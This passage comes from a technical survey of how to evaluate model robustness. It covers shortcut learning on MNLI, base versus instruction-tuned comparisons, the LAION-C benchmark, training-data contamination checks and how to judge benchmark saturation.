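A newer model that does the same might have memorised MNLI during pretraining, or it might be using a shortcut, such as guessing "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negative word. This shortcut works on MNLI because of how people wrote the items.

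Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first reproduced the old MNLI scores to within 0.6 points. They then measured how much of its performance above chance each model kept:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance)

With three possible answers, chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its above-chance performance.

| Model | Kept on MNLI (%) | Kept on ANLI (%) |
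|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 |

ANLI's items were written to fool strong models, which left fewer shortcuts in them. The difference between the columns therefore fits the shortcut explanation, but it fits memorisation poorly. In a public pretraining collection for an earlier OLMo model, the researchers found the first sentences of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, compared with only 21% of MNLI items. Across 80 comparisons, items with a source text in that collection held up no better than the others.

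The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models wrote most of the items, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. Removing function words instead, such as "not", which carry the cues, reversed this advantage. A mechanism that researchers had worked out on fine-tuned models therefore also holds for much newer ones, at least when they answer directly.

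Grok 4.7 may be an exception, as it kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. But it is the only reasoning model in the study, it was tested on fewer items, and the researchers could not correct its scores for a preference for one answer. That correction can be large. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, and it kept 49% of its performance after correction, compared with 22% by raw accuracy. Reusing the old scoring would have underestimated how well the finding transferred.

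The same result can also have another cause. Models kept much of their performance on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without MNLI's cues, because they could answer many of the questions using medical knowledge from their training.

### Rankings that changed with the setup

In 2023, the choice between a small fine-tuned model and a large prompted one seemed to depend on the test data. Yuan and colleagues compared both kinds of model on BOSS, their suite of five tasks, each with one in-distribution and three out-of-distribution datasets. The large models were LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, all long since replaced.

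The small fine-tuned models scored higher than the large prompted models on four of the five in-distribution datasets. On MNLI, for example, the small model scored 89.4% and the best large model 71.2%. At least one large model did better than the small model on 10 of the 15 out-of-distribution datasets, including ANLI, where the best large model scored 50.9% and the small model 36.2%. The small models still scored higher on all three out-of-distribution datasets for named entity recognition.

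This ranking has two weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues preferred OOD datasets on which a fine-tuned model had done especially badly, which put the small models at a disadvantage. They also could not know which datasets were OOD for the large models, because those models' training data might have included them.

They both prompted and fine-tuned T5-3B, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of how it was used. Fine-tuning on the full ID dataset gave better scores than prompting without examples on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets. So prompting does not by itself make a model more robust, and the large models' advantage probably came from their size or training. But T5-3B responds poorly to prompts, and a newer model might benefit less from fine-tuning.

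Yuan and colleagues also compared plain fine-tuning with five methods for improving robustness. Only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets, which casts doubt on earlier rankings of such methods.

FLUKE later compared fine-tuned and prompted models. Averaged over the four tasks common to all the models and all 17 kinds of change, the instability scores are about 8.9 for BERT, 8.2 for GPT-4o, 6.8 for Llama 3.1, 7.3 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for DeepSeek R1. The published overall averages look better for the newer models, with 5.3 for GPT-5 and 8.4 for BERT, but they do not cover the same tasks for every model. For example, BERT's overall figure for negation matches the average of its dialogue and sentiment scores alone.

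The ranking of models also varied by task. GPT-5 was more stable than BERT on pronouns (7.7 against 12.7) but less stable at finding names (9.3 against 7.4), where DeepSeek R1 did worst with 13.0. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust on some tasks. However, they ran both reasoning models at a temperature of 1 and the other prompted models at 0. A temperature of 1 makes answers vary at random, so some of the reasoning models' instability could have appeared even with unchanged items.

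### Base models against instruction-tuned ones

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version should show what the extra training does. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, did this for eight pairs of models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

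Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K led to very different conclusions depending on whether the prompt included solved examples. Without them, the base models did far better, leading their instruction-tuned versions by 32.7 points for Llama3-70B and 31.2 points for Kimi-K2. With eight solved examples, those gaps shrank to 3.9 and 2.1 points. Some instruction-tuned models then matched or overtook their base versions, although most of the medium-sized and large ones did not.

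The base models also led on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, in six of the eight pairs when the prompt contained no examples. Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.2% and its instruction-tuned version 70.1%. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose instruction-tuned versions were ahead by 4.8 and 2.8 points. The two largest gaps, 33.1 points for Llama3-3B and 22.6 for SmolLM-3B, need checking because the two base models come from different companies but have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

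Solved examples helped base models less reliably than Munjal and colleagues suggest. On GSM8K, four of the eight base models did worse with examples than without. On MedCalc, six improved, but SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B each lost more than 15 points.

The team also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that familiar solution methods no longer work. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% to 76.3% and Llama3-70B from 59.8% to 22.2%. These drops don't show that instruction tuning causes brittleness, since the altered problems may be harder for any model. The results also depended on the program used to grade the answers. The base version of Qwen3-14B was ahead by 10.8 points on Math-500 with one grader and by 0.8 points with another.

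Even in this study, the base and instruction-tuned models differed in sampling as well as training. The researchers forced each of the base models' 20 attempts to start with a different token, but drew the instruction-tuned models' 20 answers at random. The forced starts may have produced more varied attempts, which helps when one correct answer in 20 is enough. Munjal and colleagues make no claim about causes and leave a test with identical sampling to future work. Their results show that instruction-tuned models do not always outperform base models, but not that instruction tuning makes a model less robust. The results also provide little evidence about which version would be more reliable for a user who asks once.

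### Trends with size

Comparisons within one model family give the clearest evidence about size, because researchers can run all the models the same way. Gupta and colleagues found that larger models usually did better on CheckList, but that the gains levelled off. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. The newer 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did no better than T5-11B.

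FLUKE shows a similar pattern on GSM8K. Llama 3.1's average instability fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 4.2 with 70 billion, but was 5.5 with 405 billion. Its instability under negation was 22, 17 and 18 at the same three sizes. Scaling mostly helped with superficial changes such as typos, and going beyond 70 billion parameters brought no further improvement.

A larger model can also be more accurate and still rely on the same shortcut. OLMo 3 32B scored 10 points higher on ANLI than OLMo 3 7B, which was trained on the same data. But when nouns were removed from MNLI examples, the two models kept similar shares of their performance, 70% and 68%.

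A trend among weak models can reverse among strong ones. Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of their fine-tuned models and found that, as accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. They suggest that the models first learned shortcuts such as word overlap and only later learned the task itself. Someone who had tested only the weaker models would have predicted that ANLI accuracy would keep falling as MNLI accuracy rose.

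A model's performance on a task may be a better guide to its robustness than its size. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models questions from six datasets, varying each request in 24 ways that kept its meaning. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Differences in accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDb, where accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have been consistent on 33% to 54%.

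The link between accuracy and robustness is not perfect. On BoolQ, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%, although their accuracy differed by only a point. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to measure robustness less, since it tends to improve along with accuracy. That goes further than their evidence, which covers neither adversarial attacks nor edits that change the right answer. Adding a negation still made GPT-5 unstable on one review in six, even though sentiment analysis is among the tasks models do best.

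## Checking that the test data still differ from the training data

A test set is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to particular training data, so it can stop being OOD even if its items don't change. ImageNet-C is the standard example. Its blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage were new to classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not to models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. If one of those models scores well on ImageNet-C, the reason may be that it saw similar corruptions in training.

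How developers prepare training images also matters. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on data augmentation, which alters training images to make a model more robust. Some augmentation methods helped on ImageNet-C only because their alterations resembled the benchmark's own.

### The design of LAION-C

LAION-C, which Li and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, is meant to replace ImageNet-C for models trained on web data. Its name comes from LAION, a family of collections of captioned web images, one of which holds about 400 million. The team looked for distortions so artificial that even a collection of that size would contain very few examples, and settled on six:

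- Mosaic divides the photograph into tiles and replaces each with another photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short line segments, which keeps the colours but breaks up edges and textures.
- Geometric Shapes scatters between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the image.
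- Stickers covers it with between 100 and 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities. The team set the highest so that either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision model, would do no better than guessing. They applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave 131,040 images. With so few classes, people could take the same test. The team evaluated 58 vision models, and also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept both images and text, on a sample of 48,000 images.

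### How far LAION-C is from LAION

Li and colleagues compared LAION-C and ImageNet-C with LAION in three ways. They first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. A few matches show that a distortion is not new to the training data. But such a search doesn't show how common the distortion is, and it can't rule one out, because captions rarely mention a picture's defects. They don't describe a similar search for LAION-C's distortions. Photomosaics and glitch art exist online, so the new distortions are probably rare in LAION rather than absent.

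They then used difficulty as a proxy for distance from the training data. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the models' scores levelled off, while on LAION-C they varied widely and were much lower on average. If LAION-trained models score lower on a test, its images may well be further from their training data, but the distortion may also have destroyed the information needed to classify them.

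To check whether the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, the team fine-tuned a large LAION-trained model on more than 336,000 distorted training images. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on Mosaic, from 51% to 94% on Vertical Lines and from 25% to 67% on Stickers. Most images therefore contained enough information, and the large gains suggest that the model had not already learned these distortions from LAION. The evidence is weakest for Luminance Checkerboard, where the model scored 88% before fine-tuning.

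The third comparison used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two image collections are in the average and spread of their neural-network features. The FID was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Unlike the search, FID compares the collections as a whole, but no FID threshold defines OOD. Some of the distance also comes from differences between LAION and the original, undistorted photographs. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2025) describes an attempt to recreate ImageNet from LAION's images, and the result looked very different from the original. A large FID also doesn't rule out close matches. If only 0.1% of a 400-million-image collection resembled the test set, that would still be 400,000 images.

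The three comparisons are good evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, but they are less informative about models trained on other data. The two top scorers, both from the EVA family, were pretrained on other image collections, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. EVA models also learn by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain why they do so well when shapes or stickers cover the object. If so, their training already included something close to two of the six distortions. This training method can't be the whole explanation, because the BEiT v2 models learn in a similar way and scored under 12% on Geometric Shapes.

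### People and models on the same images

Nineteen university students each classified 600 distorted images in a darkened laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The practice images had different distortions, so nobody could learn the test distortions in advance.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" means the best of the 18 models in the published results table.

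| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 |

The best model beat the best person on four distortions, roughly tied on Glitched and lost on Mosaic. Across all six, the largest EVA model averaged 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. ResNet-50, a design from the ImageNet era, averaged 19.9%. Li and colleagues point out that people were far ahead of models in similar comparisons only a few years earlier.

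The human scores are a less demanding standard than "best human" suggests. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the best score on each distortion was the best of about six, and the 55.2% figure combines scores from different people. The students also had little time, and most of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, the source of the photographs.

The models probably did not recognise objects the way people do. At the highest intensity, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models used what was left of the background. Models and people also often made mistakes on different images. Their errors agreed at no more than about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

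Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found a similar mismatch on an older set of distorted images, where no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched one another's. The researchers also argue that "OOD" has no clear meaning for people, who have no fixed training set, and propose ranking distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. In 11 of the 65 conditions they examined, people did no better than chance, which leaves little to compare models with. An average over all intensities, like those in the table, can include such conditions, so scores at each intensity are more informative.

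### Whether artificial distortions matter

Li and colleagues argue that a test of unfamiliar input has to be artificial, because models trained on web data have probably seen every realistic corruption. Few users will need a model to classify a photograph covered in 1,200 stickers, but they regard LAION-C as a proxy for problems nobody has anticipated. They also chose distortions that test useful abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or adjusting to uneven light.

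The novelty of LAION-C's distortions is a good reason to use it to study generalisation, but it does not show that the scores predict performance in any real application. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to deliberately altered images was a weak guide to robustness under natural shifts, and Li and colleagues offer no evidence that LAION-C is different. A company whose cameras take blurry pictures still learns more from ImageNet-C, because it needs to know whether a model copes with blur, even if the model saw blur in training. The choice of benchmark also affects how models rank. Across 40 models, Kendall's tau between the ImageNet-C and LAION-C rankings was 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six changed order.

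LAION-C will become outdated too if developers train on it. Li and colleagues ask them not to, but the images are public, so anyone testing a newer model has to check again that the images differ from its training data.

### How much of CLIP's robustness came from familiar images

Finding blurred images in LAION does not prove that they explain a model's score on ImageNet-C. Testing that requires removing them and retraining the model. Two studies by overlapping teams ran this kind of test with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They removed sketches, paintings and other artistic renditions, and reached different conclusions.

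In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

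The researchers then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, a total of 8.3 million out of about 201 million. When they retrained CLIP on the remaining images, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The reference line for ImageNet-trained models predicted only about 14%, so CLIP kept about 30 points of effective robustness. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, which covers many kinds of rendition, lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 72.9% to 69.5%. The researchers concluded that highly similar images were not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

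But many other renditions were still in the training data. The team acknowledged that their method could remove sketches of dogs that resembled a test image and leave sketches of other animals. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this domain contamination, when the training data contain the same kind of material as the test, even without copies of test items. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier for that paper to separate photographs from renditions and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 study's pruning.

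They used the classifier to build a training set of 57 million photographs, then trained CLIP on it and on other sets of the same size. The table shows accuracy in percent on test sets after they removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

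When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them but almost none on photographs. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The team expects a similar loss for larger sets but did not test any.

The 2023 measurements are still valid, but their scope is narrower. Much of CLIP's robustness to renditions comes from training images in the same style as the test images, and little of it comes from near-copies. Checking only for copies of test items can therefore miss most of the problem. The result also makes it more likely that familiarity explains much of the high scores on ImageNet-C, but nobody can be sure without a similar experiment on blur and compression.

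### The same problem in text

A text model's training data can also include examples of the same type as the test items. Instruction-tuning collections, such as the one used for Flan-T5, often include the training sets of older benchmarks, rewritten as requests. If a model was tuned on training examples from both MNLI and ANLI, neither test set is OOD for it, even if its training data included no test items from either.

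Test items can also enter the training data at this stage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported ZebraLogic scores, and have since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could find the copies only because Olmo 3's training data are public, whereas the companies behind closed models do not release theirs.

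There are three common checks for contamination. Searching the training data is the most direct, so it makes sense to start there. The next best is testing the model on items written after its training, because this also works for closed models. Rewriting old items is a last resort, since the results are the hardest to interpret.

### Searching for overlap

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of text and used it to check 24 benchmarks. They split each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and labelled the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. Twelve of the benchmarks had a non-trivial share of dirty items. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for five of the 24.

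| Benchmark | The Pile (2020) | DCLM-baseline (2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Web crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

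A benchmark that was absent from training data in 2022 may be present now, and even two crawls from consecutive months can give very different results. Searching one collection therefore can't show whether a model trained on another has seen the test data. For reading-comprehension tests, the researchers searched only for the passages. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match does not mean that the questions or answers were there too.

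The main weakness of exact matching is that it misses items with the same content in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such items in Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They used a neural network to find the training examples closest in meaning to each test item, and counted an example as a "semantic duplicate" if a language model judged that solving it would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked, and for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard method for removing test items caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

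Some of these duplicates are hard to avoid. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code is likely to contain one. But duplicates can inflate a score considerably. The team fine-tuned three models on data that included reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. They based the rate of reworded items on what they had found for MBPP. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because fine-tuning on clean data lowered its accuracy.

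In a separate experiment with Olmo 3, training on MuSR duplicates raised accuracy on both halves by about 20 points but did not help on a related test. This resembles the CLIP result, as the model had learned a type of item and not just particular items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If only the main benchmark improves, contamination is a likely reason. Their own control for MuSR did not meet this standard, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

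### Items newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a question that did not exist when its training data were collected. *MathArena* (2025) therefore tested more than 50 language models on mathematics competitions from 2025. Many of the models did better than expected on AIME 2024, often by 10% to 20%, which suggests contamination.

Whether a test is new depends on the model. In *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, AIME 2025 was a valid check for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was released before the test appeared in February 2025, but not for the Qwen3 models, which were released afterward. The researchers therefore added two competitions from February 2026. They went by release dates, which are safer than stated pretraining data cutoffs because later stages of training may use newer material.

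Researchers often treat a drop in scores on material from after a model's training cutoff as a sign that its scores on older material were inflated. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that they were not. Eight leading models showed no drop on questions that a language model had written from research papers spanning 26 months, but a drop appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Earlier work had found a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, and it disappeared when the researchers had a language model rephrase the questions.

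A more basic limitation for robustness research is that a recent date rules out copies of the test item in the training data but does not rule out domain contamination. A film review written yesterday may be just like the millions of reviews in the training data. New items therefore need to vary in style as well as date, as they did in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's 2026 study, where some resembled MNLI and others lacked its best-known cues.

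### Rewritten items

Writing new questions is expensive. The 448 questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, cost more than $120,000. Many researchers therefore alter old questions instead, by replacing words with synonyms, translating them or adding wrong options. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 such methods on five benchmarks. They chose ten models that had passed three tests for contamination, then deliberately contaminated them by fine-tuning them on the benchmarks. They judged each method by two measures:

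Fidelity = share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting

Resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination

Leaving a benchmark unchanged gives perfect fidelity but can give poor resistance, while replacing it with questions on another subject does the opposite. None of the 20 methods scored well on both measures, and none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on all five datasets. Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden some of these failures, because a model can get the same number of questions right before and after rewriting even if it gets different questions right.

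Memorised content can also carry over between different wordings. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that vision-language models scored higher on the original questions after training only on paraphrases of them. A high score on reworded questions therefore doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

A low score on rewritten questions does not prove contamination either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answered the original correctly and failed the paraphrase, but in many cases they failed the original and got the paraphrase right. Memorising the original wording can't explain the second pattern, which suggests that the models are sensitive to wording. Researchers who use rewritten questions should report changes in both directions. Memorisation is a more plausible explanation if a model loses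 many more correct answers than it gains and the rewriting has not made the questions harder.

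## Deciding whether to keep, repair or retire a benchmark

A robustness benchmark can stop being useful even if its test data still differ from the training data. Scores may have bunched near the top, or the answer key may contain too many errors to judge models that rarely make any. But retiring a benchmark has a cost, because results from different years then lose their common yardstick. Four questions cover the decision:

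1. Does the benchmark still separate the models under comparison? If not, a larger test, harder items or stricter scoring may help.
2. Are the labels accurate enough for scores this high? If not, someone has to correct them and rescore the earlier models.
3. Does it still test the intended shift? If not, it can't support a claim about robustness, however good its labels are.
4. Do older results depend on it? If so, several models should take both the old test and its replacement before the old one goes.

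### What saturation means

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the loss of a benchmark's power to separate the best models reliably. Those models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. Slides for the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. The definition does not include human-level scores, since models can pass that level and still differ from one another.

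To measure saturation, the team took the best and fifth-best scores on each benchmark, s₁ and s₅. They compared the distance between the two with its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in that distance. For a test with n items:

standard error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

r = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−r²)

The index runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the five scores converge. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

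The usual formula divides by n, but the team divided by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny standard errors. This makes every standard error much larger than usual. The table shows five of their examples, and the last column gives the usual standard error, recalculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Points between first and fifth | Standard error in the index (points) | Saturation index | Usual standard error (points) |
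|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | 1.3 |

By the common 95% standard, two scores differ reliably if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. With the usual standard error, LiveCodeBench clearly separates the first and fifth scores, yet its index counts as high saturation. With the larger standard error, even Humanity's Last Exam doesn't separate the first and fifth scores, although Akhtar and colleagues say it has strong discriminative power. Some extra allowance for noise is reasonable because scores also vary with prompts and settings, but the square root of the test size doesn't measure that variation.

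The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding about any one of them. When the team replaced √n with n, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index also leaves out the second condition, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling and so always counts the top models as close to it. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its scores are around 79%, a pattern Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation.

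### A difference of five answers

Math-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% (496 correct answers) and Claude Opus 4 shared fourth place with 98.2% (491). The usual standard error of the difference is 0.72 points, so the scores would have to be at least 1.4 points apart to differ reliably. With about 1,000 problems, a one-point difference would be just large enough to count as reliable. Even then, a model that was truly one point better would show a reliable difference only about half the time.

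Because both models answered the same problems, comparing them problem by problem is usually more sensitive than comparing their total scores. The most favourable case for o3 is that it solved every problem Claude Opus 4 solved, plus five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five problems would be equally likely to favour either model. The chance of all five favouring the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference between these two scores can't be statistically significant, whichever problems each model solved.

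Two models' robustness gaps are harder to tell apart than their single scores. Suppose two models each score about 97% on 500 ID items and 96% on 500 OOD items. Comparing their gaps involves four scores, each with its own chance variation. If that variation is independent, the gaps have to differ by about 3.2 points to be told apart reliably. A paper that reports a gap 2 points smaller on tests of this size shows very little, unless an item-by-item comparison gives a clearer result.

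Saturation also depends on which models a study compares. A test on which every frontier model scores 98% may still separate small fine-tuned classifiers well. A team comparing spam filters should use its own models' scores in this calculation, not those on the public leaderboard.

### What predicted saturation

Akhtar and colleagues gathered benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from widely cited papers, then added some to cover more languages and formats. They kept 60, all text-only, and recorded 14 properties of each. Twenty-nine had a saturation index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Because of how the index works, the 29 include both stagnated and saturated benchmarks.

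Age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that combined the properties. The evidence on age is weaker when benchmarks are compared by age alone. Of those under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The finding on size partly reflects how the index is calculated. If Math-500 had 5,000 problems, the same two scores would give an index of 0.76 instead of 0.92. Statistical theory already implies that larger tests separate models better.

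Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups did differ in age, and Math-500 is also expert-written. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed to last longer, but they were 16 months younger on average. Open-ended answers gave no visible protection against saturation compared with multiple choice, and neither did varied wording compared with templates.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and advise against relying on secrecy alone. This finding has attracted the most attention but deserves the least, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Private items can also keep test answers out of the training data, which matters for robustness even if scores converge just as fast.

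They suggest repairing a benchmark by adding test items, using harder ones, scoring subgroups of items separately and regularly replacing old items. None of these is guaranteed to work. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions and still had the highest index of the five examples in the table.

### Labels at high scores

A few errors in an answer key matter little when models score 60%, but when models score 98%, those errors can account for most of the answers marked wrong. If five of Math-500's 500 answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 99%, and the lost percentage point would be as large as the gap between first and fifth place. A model could score above 99% only by reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it had memorised them.

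Label errors can also create a robustness gap. If 1% of the ID labels and 4% of the OOD labels are wrong, a perfect model has a gap of 3 points. This is a realistic risk for tests made by altering older items, since the alteration may change the right answer.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. These 40 were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also older (51.5 months on average, against 30.9), so people had had longer to find the problems. Faulty scoring can also hold scores down, so progress on a benchmark can stall while models are still improving. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report which found that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

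A sensible check for label errors starts with the items that most of the best models get wrong, where such errors are likely to be common. It should also include a random sample of items the models get right, because correcting only the labels that models disagree with can raise their scores but not lower them. After the corrections, the team needs to rescore the saved answers of earlier models and give the revised benchmark a new version number, or old and new scores will not be comparable.

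### Repairs that don't restore the shift

Adding items or cleaning labels can't make a benchmark's data new to models that were trained on similar data. Adding 100,000 blurred photographs to ImageNet-C would help it separate models, but the blur, unlike LAION-C's distortions, would still be familiar to models trained on web images. It therefore makes sense to compare the test with the training data before making any other repair.

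### What a high average can hide

A test can look saturated because of how researchers score it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single attempts. To pass a family, a model had to answer all the variants correctly on repeated attempts. The five averaged 85.8% by that standard, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

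Weaker models lost much more. All twelve models whose results the paper highlights scored at least 98.5% when one success in four attempts was enough, but the lowest pass rate among them under the strict rule was 18.6%. Some models that nearly always found the right answer within four attempts could not find it dependably.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer each question. Suppose both are right 97% of the time, but one always misses the same 3 questions in every 100, while the other has a 3% chance of missing any question. Over four attempts, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly every time, and the second only 89%. The first model's failures are also easier to find and guard against.

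As with contrast sets, part of the drop in *Humanity's First Exam* is arithmetic. Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that, so their errors seem to cluster on particular questions. The arithmetic also matters to anyone who chains model calls. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that small error rates can add up to failure on most multi-step tasks. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a 23-step task would fail more than half the time.

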